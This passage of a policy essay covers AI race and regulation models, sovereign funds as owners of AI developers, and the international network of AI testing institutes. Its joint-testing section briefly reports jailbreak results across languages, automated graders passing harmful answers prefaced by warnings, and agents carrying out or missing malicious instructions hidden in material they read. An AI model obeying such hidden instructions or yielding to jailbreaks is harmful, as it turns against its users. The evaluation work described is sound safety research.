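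In their simplest example, the final product has a safety level of 0.50 without regulation. If the firms split revenue equally, each provides half of that. If a regulator then requires the specialist, but not the general developer, to reach 0.49, the developer can stop paying for safety altogether because it knows the specialist will meet the requirement. The product's safety level then falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

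The effect can be larger. With the same equal split, any minimum between about 0.38 and 0.50 lowers safety to that minimum, so a minimum of about 0.38 cuts safety by about a quarter. Laufer and colleagues also show that regulating both firms can work much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1.0, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25. Without a rule, neither firm can trust the other to make the extra investment, even though both prefer this outcome.

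Something similar could happen between countries. Governments might impose modest safety duties on companies that use AI, and the country where the AI's developers are based might demand less of them in response. This is only a possibility, because Laufer and colleagues did not model governments, which have motives besides revenue. But it suggests that new rules on users should not replace demands on the original developer.

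### When self-interest could support a moratorium

States may match each other's restraint out of self-interest alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose once whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all economically relevant work. In the model, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that harms both states equally if the winner raced, and no chance of one if the winner paused.

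The result depends on how bad each state thinks a catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning safely. Suppose that the states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing, and the model's uncertainty setting is 0.1, the lower of the two that the researchers plot. Their formulas then give these outcomes:

| Cost of catastrophe, relative to the value of winning | What the states do |
|---|---|
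| Below about 1.6 | Both race |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause |
| Above about 8.9 | Both pause, whatever each expects |

In the middle range, each state prefers a joint pause to a joint race but would rather race than pause alone, so the states need to trust each other but don't need to change their goals. Restraint is also strongly superadditive. If one state pauses alone, the other wins 82% of the time, so the risk falls only from 15% to 12.3%. If both pause, the risk falls to zero, a reduction about 2.7 times the sum of the two separate reductions.

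When one state is ahead of the other, the two may choose different policies. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both follow the same policy, and a catastrophe is about 1.4 to 3.6 times as bad as winning is good, the leader pauses but the laggard still races. A pause is easier to sustain if losing is less disastrous or if the states are less certain who would win. Roussel and colleagues expect that a pause would be harder to sustain with more states.

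Several of the model's assumptions favour restraint. A state that pauses can still win the race, so a pause is more like careful development than a permanent ban. The model also assumes that both states know whether the danger is real and that the race ends with the first winner. The researchers cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of safety institutes as evidence that governments increasingly fear a catastrophe, but these do not show what the US or Chinese government would give up. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

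*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a more pessimistic model, in which states may race even if each expects to lose by racing. Kapelko (2026) explains in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* that the leader and follower in this model face the same expected loss from catastrophe, so that loss cancels out when a state compares leading with following.

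Suppose that entering the race costs 1 unit, the follower gets 20% of the prize, AI is safe half the time and each side loses 10 units in a catastrophe. Leading is then better than following once the prize is worth more than 3.3 units, but the leader can expect a net gain only if it is worth more than 15. The two models differ mainly in whether a state's own restraint changes the danger. If a rival will build the same unsafe system anyway, fear of catastrophe gives a state little reason to hold back.

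### Which way the balance tips

Product safety rules are the most likely to spread to other countries, especially if the country that sets them has a large market and companies cannot cheaply make separate versions for different markets. Limits on the pace of development need other countries to join sooner, because a foreign rival can ignore them without losing customers, and each month of delay may reduce the leader's advantage.

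Partners also need to know whether the others are complying. National institutes could help provide that information, even if they never find a dangerous model. In the two-country scenario from *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower would need 12 months to secretly catch up with the paused leader if it began at the start of a joint pause. If it began two years later, it would need only 5.7 months, because both countries would have kept adding computing power. Gan calculates that after about 19 months, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the pause was worth. Halving the cost of monitoring would delay that point to about 32 months.

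Closer rivals need to detect cheating sooner. If the follower were still six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months from the start. Deterring it would then take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at Gan's original cost neither country would agree to the pause.

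## National AI funds as owners and as payers for safety

Governments have much less power to regulate AI developers abroad, but they keep their rights as shareholders in them. The state investment funds of Singapore and Qatar, for example, already own part of an American developer, though neither country can order it to stop a training run. Some politicians, companies and researchers want public ownership on a much larger scale, mainly to share the profits of AI and partly to make it safer. Governments can also pay for safety research without owning shares.

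### From a share to a safer decision

A share gives its owner a claim on a company's profits and usually a vote. Shareholders elect directors and approve major changes such as mergers, but they don't vote on whether to train or release a model. Executives make those decisions under the board's supervision. A fund that wants to stop a dangerous release therefore needs allies on the board, a veto in its investment contract, or enough influence to persuade the executives.

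The fund also has to know about the danger. Directors can ask for test results and incident reports. An investor without a board seat may negotiate information rights, but these usually cover accounts and budgets. And the fund must be willing to lose money, because a developer can lose customers and its lead during a delay of a few months.

A fund can prevent a dangerous release only if it learns of the danger, can change the decision and accepts the cost. If it meets each condition half the time, it prevents one dangerous release in eight. A national testing institute could tell the fund about dangers, and the two might then achieve more together than separately. But once a developer's shares trade publicly, an institute that passes confidential results to a fund risks involving the fund in insider trading.

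### Half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the US Senate in June 2026. It covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI, including developers of large models and makers of chips and advanced robots. Each company would issue new shares to the government until the government held 50% of every class of share. This would halve each existing shareholder's percentage stake, for example from 20% to 10%. Companies with other lines of business, such as Google, would have 90 days to split off their AI work.

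Sen. Bernie Sanders's office calls this a one-time tax in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. But under the bill's text, companies would also owe the government shares whenever they issued more, for instance to pay staff.

Because the fund would receive half of each class of shares, founders could not use special shares to outvote it. With exactly half the votes, it could block any proposal that needs a majority but could not pass one alone. Seven commissioners would cast the fund's votes and fill as many board seats as its stake allowed. The new directors would have legal protection when they put public safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit, which would remove one of the main obstacles to a safety-minded owner.

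The commission's independence is less secure. The president would appoint its members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, with no more than four from one party, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. CEPR, a left-leaning American think tank, doubts that this protection would last, because the Supreme Court has let the president choose who runs nearly every agency. CEPR concludes that the fund would give Donald Trump more power to steer AI. A president who wanted faster development could use the same votes to get it.

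The bill might also weaken the race between companies. In a comment on the forum thread *Is Bernie's AI sovereign wealth fund proposal good or bad* (ScienceMon, 2026), Michael Dickens suggested that the bill would reduce developers' incentive to take risks. This holds only if owners care about something besides money. Suppose racing would earn an owner 10 units, and the owner counts the added danger to their own life as a loss of 6. They race. If the state takes half the profit, the gain falls to 5, which no longer outweighs the danger, so they stop. An owner who ignores the danger would keep racing, because they would still gain 5.

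A public owner that held half of every competing AI company would have little financial reason to care which one won, so it might prefer that they all slow down. But the US Senate bill forbids the commission from voting its shares in a way that coordinates the conduct of competing companies. An agreed slowdown would probably break that rule, while demanding similar safety tests at each company might not.

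The senator's office values the fund at $7 trillion and expects a 5% annual payout to give everyone in America more than $1,000. *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026) cites a June survey in which about seven in ten Americans supported the transfer. The fund would give voters a direct interest in AI share prices. A safety rule that cut the companies' value by a fifth would eventually cost each recipient about $200 a year.

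### Smaller stakes and foreign shareholders

OpenAI's version is much smaller. In April 2026 the company called for a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, but it left open where the money would come from. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier suggested a 2.5% tax on companies above a certain valuation, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. By July the company was discussing a 5% stake for the government. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) values the stake at about $42.6 billion and reports that other American developers would hand over similar stakes. *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, by Hill and Menke, calculates that 5% of six leading companies would be worth about $800 billion.

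The Senate bill also lists Anthropic as a supporter of a sovereign fund, which overstates the company's position. In *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), Anthropic included national funds with AI stakes among nine groups of ideas for further study, reserved them for scenarios with fast economic change, and said the ideas were not necessarily its own policy. It went slightly further in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), naming sovereign wealth models as a possible response to unprecedented unemployment. Both ideas are mainly meant to share income, though Anthropic noted in the 2025 post that government investment could also shape the AI sector's behaviour.

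The Trump administration has bought stakes in companies without creating a fund. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* describes holdings in chips, minerals and other industries, and no single law governs how they are managed. The largest is nearly 10% of the chipmaker Intel. The government got no board seat with that stake and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Trump told TIME that he might do something similar with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. In November he said he would have loved a stake in Nvidia but worried about legal problems such as insider trading. According to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), a deal with the AI developers would probably need an act of Congress, since the Intel stake relied on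 an existing law about chips.

*Lead, Own, Share*, the paper that Matrice Jacobine posted, considers what other states could buy. It distinguishes savings funds, which invest for future generations, from stabilisation funds, which protect the budget from shocks, and strategic funds, which build up chosen industries. Any of them could invest in developers, computing infrastructure or the companies that supply it. The type of fund matters for catastrophic risk because a savings fund with a small holding in an existing developer adds no competitor, while a strategic fund might finance a new national developer and so add to the race.

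In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) would open the leading developers to investors from everywhere, including rival powers, perhaps capping any one country's share at 20%. The host government would still regulate the company but would promise not to seize it. Bostrom hopes that a rival state with a share of the profits and some votes would feel less need to race, though he accepts that current foreign participation is far too low to make any rival give up its own programme.

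His most interesting suggestion for coordination is to separate votes from profits. Everyone could buy ordinary shares with one vote each, while shares with 10 or 1,000 votes might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. If one share in every thousand carried 1,000 votes and the rest carried one each, the high-vote shares would carry just over half the votes. Access to them could be a strong reward for joining an agreement, but only if the founders and the host state were willing to give up that much control.

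The proposals differ in how much profit and how much power they would give the public.

| Arrangement | Public share of profits | Public power over the company |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | 50% | Half the votes in every class, plus directors |
| OpenAI's suggestion | 5% | Not yet public |
| Intel model | Nearly 10% | No board seat, and votes mostly follow the board |
| Non-voting shares in place of company tax, proposed by CEPR | 21% or more | None |
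| Golden share, as at US Steel | Can be zero | Veto over certain decisions |
| Open global investment | Whatever each country buys, up to a limit | Votes, possibly more for countries that accept safety rules |

### The sovereign funds that already hold shares

Gulf and Singaporean funds own most of the known sovereign stakes in frontier developers. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, holds stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) notes that MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. Zawya reports that the Qatar Investment Authority joined three successive Anthropic funding rounds between September 2025 and May 2026. The last raised $65 billion and valued the company at $965 billion. GIC (2026), one of Singapore's two large state investors, announced that it had co-led that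 round. Temasek, the other, also took part. Norway's fund invests mainly in listed companies and owns roughly 1% of several American technology groups, including Alphabet and Microsoft.

Much less is public about what rights these funds have. EnterpriseAM, a business newsletter, could not establish whether MGX's investments came with board seats, which it thought would give the fund unprecedented access. Some earlier sovereign holdings clearly gave their owners little formal power. When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, a company owned by Abu Dhabi's Mubadala fund bought about $500 million of them, and CNBC reported that the shares had no voting rights.

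Investors can still have influence without votes. In a 2025 memo that Wired obtained, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company wanted purely financial investment from Gulf states. He conceded that the prospect of more money in later rounds could give those investors some soft power. A developer that needs tens of billions of dollars every few months will probably listen to an investor that has already invested three times. There is no public evidence that any sovereign fund has used such influence to ask for more safety.

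### Twelve funds with 3% each

Shareholder votes are the clearest case in which several funds could achieve what none could alone. Suppose that twelve national funds each own 3% of a developer, and that a proposal to weaken its safety charter needs two-thirds of all votes, so just over a third can block it. If every other shareholder supports the proposal, the twelve funds can block it with their combined 36%, but eleven would have only 33% and fail. Blocking the proposal is therefore a threshold task, in which the funds have no effect on the outcome unless enough of them vote the same way.

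The result is less impressive when nobody knows how the other shareholders will vote. Suppose opposition among them is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and their full 64%. One fund then raises the chance of a successful block by 4.7 percentage points, and all twelve raise it by 52, slightly less than the 56 points that twelve separate gains would add up to. Funds achieve more together than the sum of their separate effects mainly when the other shareholders reliably follow the management.

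Such a coalition is affordable. At Anthropic's May valuation, a 3% stake would cost about $29 billion, or 5% of the $580 billion that Qatar's fund manages. The legal obstacles are more serious than the cost.

Few shareholder decisions need a two-thirds vote. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies with a stated public mission. Until 2020, Delaware, where most large American companies register, required a two-thirds vote before such a company could abandon its mission. A simple majority is now enough unless the company's charter requires more. Blocking a majority would take 17 funds with 3% each.

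Special shares can also defeat the coalition. If founders hold 10% of the shares with ten votes each, they have 53% of the votes, and the twelve funds' 36% of the shares gives them only 19%. This is how Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta and Alphabet's founders control Alphabet. At Anthropic, a trust with no financial stake can elect most of the directors, and at OpenAI, a non-profit foundation appoints them. Those two arrangements are meant to protect the companies' missions, so the funds might not want to overcome them.

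Funds that act together also face legal risks. Under American securities law, investors who agree to vote as a bloc must disclose the agreement once they jointly own more than 5% of a listed company. Bostrom notes that the US committee that reviews foreign investment can limit foreign owners' votes and access to information. In 2024 Texas and other states brought an antitrust suit against three large asset managers, alleging that they had used holdings in rival coal producers to reduce output, and in August 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead. Funds that used their shares in several AI developers to slow all of them down could face a similar claim.

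Funds need fewer partners to use a few lesser shareholder powers. Bostrom points out that foreign governments could sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its mission. Delaware allows such a suit from shareholders who together own 2% of a private company, so four funds with 0.5% each could sue together but not alone. Once the company is listed, $2 million of shares is enough, so the funds would no longer need each other to sue.

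Investors can also win over other shareholders. In 2021 the hedge fund Engine No. 1, which owned only 0.02% of ExxonMobil, won three seats on the company's board after large asset managers and public pension funds supported its candidates. But Engine No. 1 had argued that Exxon's neglect of the energy transition was losing shareholders money. A coalition that asked shareholders to accept lower returns for safety would find it much harder to win their votes.

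### Owners who protect their asset

The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) argue in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* that public ownership would change the government more than the companies. They expect a government with large AI holdings to relax regulation, suppress competition and encourage adoption to protect its investment. They think this is why AI billionaires are open to the idea. The British magazine Prospect suggests that Sam Altman may likewise see giving up 5% of OpenAI as a small concession for protection against regulation.

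Norway is their main example. Its oil fund, the largest sovereign wealth fund in the world, owns shares in many oil companies without turning them green, and Norway still issues licences to drill in the Arctic. But this evidence confuses the fund's shareholdings with Norway's dependence on its own oil. The fund invests only abroad and may not hold more than 10% of the votes in a listed company. Norway depends on its own oil mostly in other ways, including a 78% tax on petroleum profits and the state's direct ownership of two-thirds of the oil company Equinor, so it would want to keep drilling even if the fund owned no oil shares.

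Norway's history partly supports both sides. It has taxed carbon emissions from its offshore oil industry since 1991, so a state can regulate an industry it profits from. Its fund has sold many coal companies and excluded others on ethical grounds. In 2024 it voted against a senior Exxon director over the company's lawsuit against climate activists, though other shareholders re-elected him comfortably. But in November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended the fund's ethical exclusions while the government reviewed them. Ministers feared the rules might force the fund to sell large American technology companies, which had become some of its most valuable holdings. This is close to the behaviour Sanders and Schneier predict.

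Matrice Jacobine, replying in ScienceMon's thread, called the argument very weak because the economy already depends on AI companies doing well. A rough calculation supports this for small stakes. A government that taxes company profits at 21% already receives 21 cents of each extra dollar of profit. A 5% shareholding would raise that to about 25 cents, but the Sanders plan would raise it to about 60. The same calculation weakens the alternative that Sanders and Schneier prefer, which separates the two goals by using taxes on AI to share the wealth and publicly built models to influence the industry. A state that relies on AI taxes also loses revenue when AI slows down.

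Other defenders rely on the design of the fund. The Hoover Institution, a conservative research centre at Stanford, points to Canada's public pension investor, which has an independently selected board and assets legally separate from the government's budget. Politicians cannot easily change its rules, because that requires broad agreement among the provinces as well as the federal government. Ma (2026), in *AI needs its own sovereign fund*, similarly argues that well-designed funds can keep ownership separate from regulation. Such design protects honest investment better than it protects safety. Canada's board is independent so that it can pursue returns without political interference, and a manager with that mandate has no reason to support a costly delay for safety.

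For safety alone, a golden share is better than an ordinary one. It can give the state a veto over specified decisions, such as moving model weights abroad, without a claim on profits that would tempt the state to protect the share price. The US government obtained a golden share in US Steel in 2025. But it can exert considerable control over AI companies without owning shares, as it did with the order that took Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026. Host states therefore gain the least new power from shares and have the most serious conflict of interest. A foreign fund may give its government influence it could not get otherwise, and that government has less regulatory power for ownership to compromise.

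### Public money for safety research

Research funds avoid that conflict, and their effects are easier to add up. If there are more good projects than the funds can pay for, a second fund of the same size supports about as much research as the first, though three things can change this.

Duplication lowers the combined value of national funds' spending on safety. If two funds finance independent attempts at the same problem, each with a 40% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%, not 80%. If both choose the same method and it cannot work, the second grant is wasted. A public register of grants would help funders avoid accidental repetition while still paying for deliberate checks of important results.

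Large projects can need more money than one fund has. If an experiment on a frontier-sized model costs 30 units, three funds with 10 each can afford it only by pooling their money. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with the Alignment Project, which began in July 2025 with £15 million from backers including companies, charities and Canada's AI safety institute. That is little compared with developers' budgets, and too little to train a frontier model for research.

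Sharing research results greatly increases their value, but the benefits are superadditive, meaning greater together than the sum of what each project would provide alone, only when discoveries build on one another. For example, one team may need another team's collection of deceptive models to test its method for detecting deception. Suppose instead that twelve countries each make one independent discovery worth 1 unit to every country that knows of it. The total benefit is 12 units if they keep their discoveries secret and 144 if they share them. But each shared discovery would have been worth 12 units to the world even if no other country had funded research, so the separate benefits also add up to 144.

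An ownership fund could easily pay for all this. One per cent of the Sanders fund's expected annual payout would be about $3.5 billion. But the bill directs the money to household payments and services such as health care and housing, and does not mention safety research. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) offers grants of up to $100,000, but these are for work on its economic and social policy ideas.

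### The Santiago Principles

Sovereign funds already have a common code of conduct. In 2007 and 2008, many Western governments worried that funds from China, Russia and the Gulf would buy companies for political reasons. In response, a group of states with such funds drew up the Santiago Principles in 2008 with help from the International Monetary Fund. These are 24 voluntary rules on governance, investment and disclosure, which the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds (IFSWF) now promotes.

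The principles were meant to keep politics out of investment, which makes them an awkward model for safety. Under them, funds should base decisions on economic and financial grounds and vote to protect the financial value of their investments. They may consider other factors only if they disclose them. A fund could therefore announce in advance that it will support independent testing at AI developers even when this lowers returns, but a secret agreement among twelve funds to slow a company down would violate the principles.

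Compliance with the principles has been uneven. Members mostly assess themselves, and the forum cannot punish a fund that falls short. The political scientist Sven Behrendt found in a 2010 assessment for the Carnegie Endowment that funds from democracies generally followed the principles more closely than others. Edwin Truman's scoreboards at the Peterson Institute, which cover much of the same ground, show that average transparency has improved since 2007. They also show a persistent gap between Norway's fund, at or near the top, and some Gulf funds far below it. Several of the largest sovereign investors in frontier AI are from the Gulf. Less is known about secretive funds because most research concentrates on those that publish the necessary data.

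The forum has begun to work on AI. IFSWF's *Concentration and Convergence* (2026) describes an AI initiative led by Mubadala, a co-founder of MGX. It also reports that sovereign investment is concentrating in a smaller group of trusted countries. If more funds end up as shareholders in the same few American developers, they will find it easier to organise a joint position on safety, but they will all depend on the same host state to respect their rights. As a modest first step, each fund could publish how it votes on safety proposals and what information it receives from developers. The Sanders bill would require its commission to publish its votes every quarter, and the Santiago Principles already ask funds to disclose their general approach to voting.

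## What the existing network of national AI institutes does

National AI testing institutes have worked together since 2024. Their International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the closest existing example of many national oversight bodies trying to reinforce one another. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

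### A change of name

Governments launched the network in 2024 without settling what it would do. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, urged the members to agree on objectives, deliverables and timelines before their first meeting, held in San Francisco that November.

The national institutes called their network the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when they renamed it in San Diego and made the UK its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and adds that people will adopt AI only if they trust it. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) pointed out that the new name omits the word "safety".

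Two members of the network had already dropped "safety" from their names. The UK's AI Safety Institute had become the AI Security Institute, and the Trump administration had turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Wählisch (2026) notes in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that CAISI's revised mission gives more weight to national security, innovation and American competitiveness.

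The network's new name suggests that its members find it easier to agree on how to measure AI than on how dangerous it is. The joint tests had focused on methods from the start, so the renaming made less practical difference than it might seem.

### Three joint tests

The network has published three joint tests of AI models.

| Published | Models | What the tests covered | Languages | Institutes that ran models |
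|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, multilingual ability | 14 | US, UK, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Safeguards against five kinds of harm, hacking ability | 10 | Singapore, UK, Australia, Japan |
| July 2025 | Unnamed | Fraud, data leaks and hacking by AI agents | 9 | Singapore, UK, EU, Australia, France, South Korea |

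The first test was a trial run on easy material, but it gave the clearest example of institutes correcting one another. Three institutes gave Llama 3.1 the same school mathematics problems, and Singapore scored the model at 89.9%, the UK at 94.8% and the US at 96.4% (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The teams compared their code and logs and found that the differences came from how their software extracted the model's answers and how much text it let the model write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

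On the reading test, the three teams deliberately used different instructions, and their scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7 out of 100. The American team got the highest score by giving the model detailed instructions and having it reason step by step. A government that saw only the British result would have underestimated what the model could do.

For the second test, institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English to check whether safeguards hold in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) reports that one model responded acceptably 85% of the time on average and the other 74%. Acceptable responses were generally slightly less common in other languages than in English. The models were weakest against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards.

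Another AI model also graded the responses, and human reviewers disagreed with it in 18.9% of cases in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. In most of these disagreements, the response began with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the automated grader accepted it. Reviewers also caught problems that had little to do with language. For example, the Canadian reviewers pointed out that one test of copyright violations used T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, whose copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

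The UK led the part of the second test that measured hacking ability. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), members agreed at the start to use the same software, Britain's Inspect, which saved time they might otherwise have spent reconciling results.

The third test covered agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that one agent passed 46% of the fraud and data-leak tasks on average and the other 23%. These rates were well below those for conversation in the second test, although the models and tasks differed.

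The Canadian reviewers found that one model protected private information better in Farsi than in English. They concluded that this was because the model was less capable in Farsi and often failed to carry out malicious instructions hidden in the material it read. They expect models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves, which can't be seen from the pass rate alone.

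The hacking results did not hold up as well. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. Seah and colleagues warned that this finding might not apply to more capable models, and it did not apply to the newer models AISI later tested with a limit of 50 million tokens.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined each member's documented role in the tests and found that the institutes leading each test also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third test, but Singapore ran them. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the tests. However, either may have chosen its role, and the reports may leave out some of the participants' work.

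Automated grading of the agents was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice the errors in Kiswahili, but they had no control over the grading system. The network therefore has ten members but fewer than ten independent testers. A mistake by Singapore in setting up the main fraud tests could have affected the results in all nine languages.

The United States did not take part in the third test, and Adan and colleagues found no joint test by the network after it.

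### The best-practice document

Since then, the network has worked mainly on guidance. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points members had agreed on by February 2026. For example, evaluators should state a test's purpose, describe their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the test, and report how uncertain the results are. Members left open whether a test should start from a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to real harm.

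The national institutes completed their first best-practice document at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document is for third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test AI models. It covers how to choose a test, get the best performance out of a model, and check for faults in the software.

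The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science limited its guidance to automated tests that already exist, because new evaluators will probably run these first. The guidance doesn't cover how to interpret the results. It also omits the kinds of test that bear most directly on catastrophic risk: attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, studies of how likely a model is to misbehave, and experiments on how much a model helps people do things they could not do otherwise. Members plan to work on agents next.

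Much of the document builds on draft guidance from NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, so it is partly one country's work adopted more widely. But it also tells evaluators to check automated grades against human judgements on a representative sample, the main practical lesson of the second and third joint tests.

### Budgets and legal powers

The members have very unequal resources. The Indian Express reports that the British institute has roughly 100 employees and £360 million (about $480 million) of government money, while CAISI will receive about $10 million in 2026. The British figure probably covers several years, but even spread over ten, it would be nearly five times CAISI's 2026 funding each year.

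The British institute has no regulatory power. It cannot compel a developer to share a model, and changing this would require legislation (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Its researchers also receive no information about how developers train the leading models.

CAISI also tests models under agreements with their developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May to its partners, OpenAI and Anthropic. A small institute in the host state can therefore have wide access. But other members benefit only if CAISI can share its findings, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported in June that the institute's freedom to publish was in doubt.

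The European Union has the clearest legal power over developers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from companies that provide general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

Britain has the most money for testing of any member of the network, but it has no legal power over developers. The EU can fine them, and the United States can give orders to most of the leading ones. A danger that Britain found could in principle lead to a European fine or an American order, but there seems to be no public example yet.

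### Agreements between two countries, and new institutes

Some pairs of members cooperate more closely. ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* describes a memorandum under which the British institute and a new Australian one will share what they learn about AI capabilities, do research together and exchange staff. The UK had made a similar agreement with the United States before the network existed, and the British institute began joint testing with its American counterpart.

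Australia contributed to joint testing before it had its own institute. For the third joint test, it drew on researchers from its national science agency, a university and several smaller organisations, according to the Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). A country with good researchers can evidently take part in technical work without first creating a new state body, though it may find it harder to keep that work going between projects.

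Germany decided in June 2026 to create an institute, and four cities are competing to host it. Wählisch reports disagreement about its mandate. The industry association Bitkom wants it to concentrate on threats from frontier models to national security and technological sovereignty. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence also want it to cover subjects such as privacy, employment and healthcare.

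The German government has also not settled who could demand changes if the institute found a serious danger. Who holds that power matters more for catastrophic risk than the breadth of the institute's mandate. Germany could arrange for a purely technical institute to pass such findings to the EU's AI Office, which can enforce the law.

### Who got to test Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it did not release to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The Indian Express reports that the British institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. The institute released its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely.

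None of the network's eight other non-American members had access to the model. They could use the British findings, and since testing is partly a best-shot task, one strong institute may have given them much of what they needed. But they could not test the model themselves to check those findings, and Britain had access only because Anthropic had agreed.

That access ended on 1 September, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the British institute. In a letter quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had the model. OpenAI, by contrast, let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release.

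Later that month the White House asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had reviewed them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request. Accounts differ on whether the request is why Britain did not get Mythos 5.1.

In October the US government restored Britain's early access to new AI models for safety tests. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes this to lobbying by Britain's AI minister, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. The new position, as described in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), lets American developers give Britain early access without getting into trouble with their own government, but nothing obliges them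 to do so.

The White House has also taken a larger role in deciding which other organisations can use restricted models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI need government approval for the partners they admit to their special access programmes. The White House calls participation voluntary, but people who spoke to CNBC disagreed. A foreign institute may therefore need the goodwill of both the developer and the host state.

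### Testing without the power to compel

Wählisch criticises the institutes' dependence on companies' cooperation. An institute may find a dangerous ability but be unable to make the company strengthen its safeguards, delay a release or submit the model for another test. It may also hesitate to criticise a company whose next model it wants access to. The company can mention government testing in its reports without disclosing what the testers found or whether they thought its response was adequate.

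Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that the British institute's voluntary testing has identified dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release. Developers may also share more with researchers who want to help them fix a problem than with a regulator that could fine them for it.

A British law would also have solved only part of the problem in September. Parliament could require companies to share a model before selling it in Britain, but the host state was asking them not to share it. A company facing both demands would probably obey the government that can shut down its data centres, and delay or cancel the British release. Companies would find it harder to ignore binding standards across several large markets.

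### China outside the network

China has an institute similar to Britain's, according to The Indian Express, but that institute is not in the network. Members can test Chinese open-weight models after release, as the UK and the United States did with Kimi K3. But the network gives them no way to test a Chinese model before release, when its developer could still change it or keep it private.

China's absence also means that Chinese and American testers cannot use the network to check each other's results, although a shared view of the danger would be particularly valuable between those two countries. But the present members probably find it easier to discuss weaknesses in their own companies' models without China. Including China might therefore work better for sharing general methods than for sharing findings about cyberattacks or weapons.

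### What the institutes added by working together

Before the network's first meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, recommended that it choose work in which collaboration would achieve more than the institutes could achieve separately. The corrected mathematics score from the first joint test comes closest to this, because comparing two different scores revealed a possible mistake that neither score would have revealed alone. However, two separate teams within one institute could have found the same fault.

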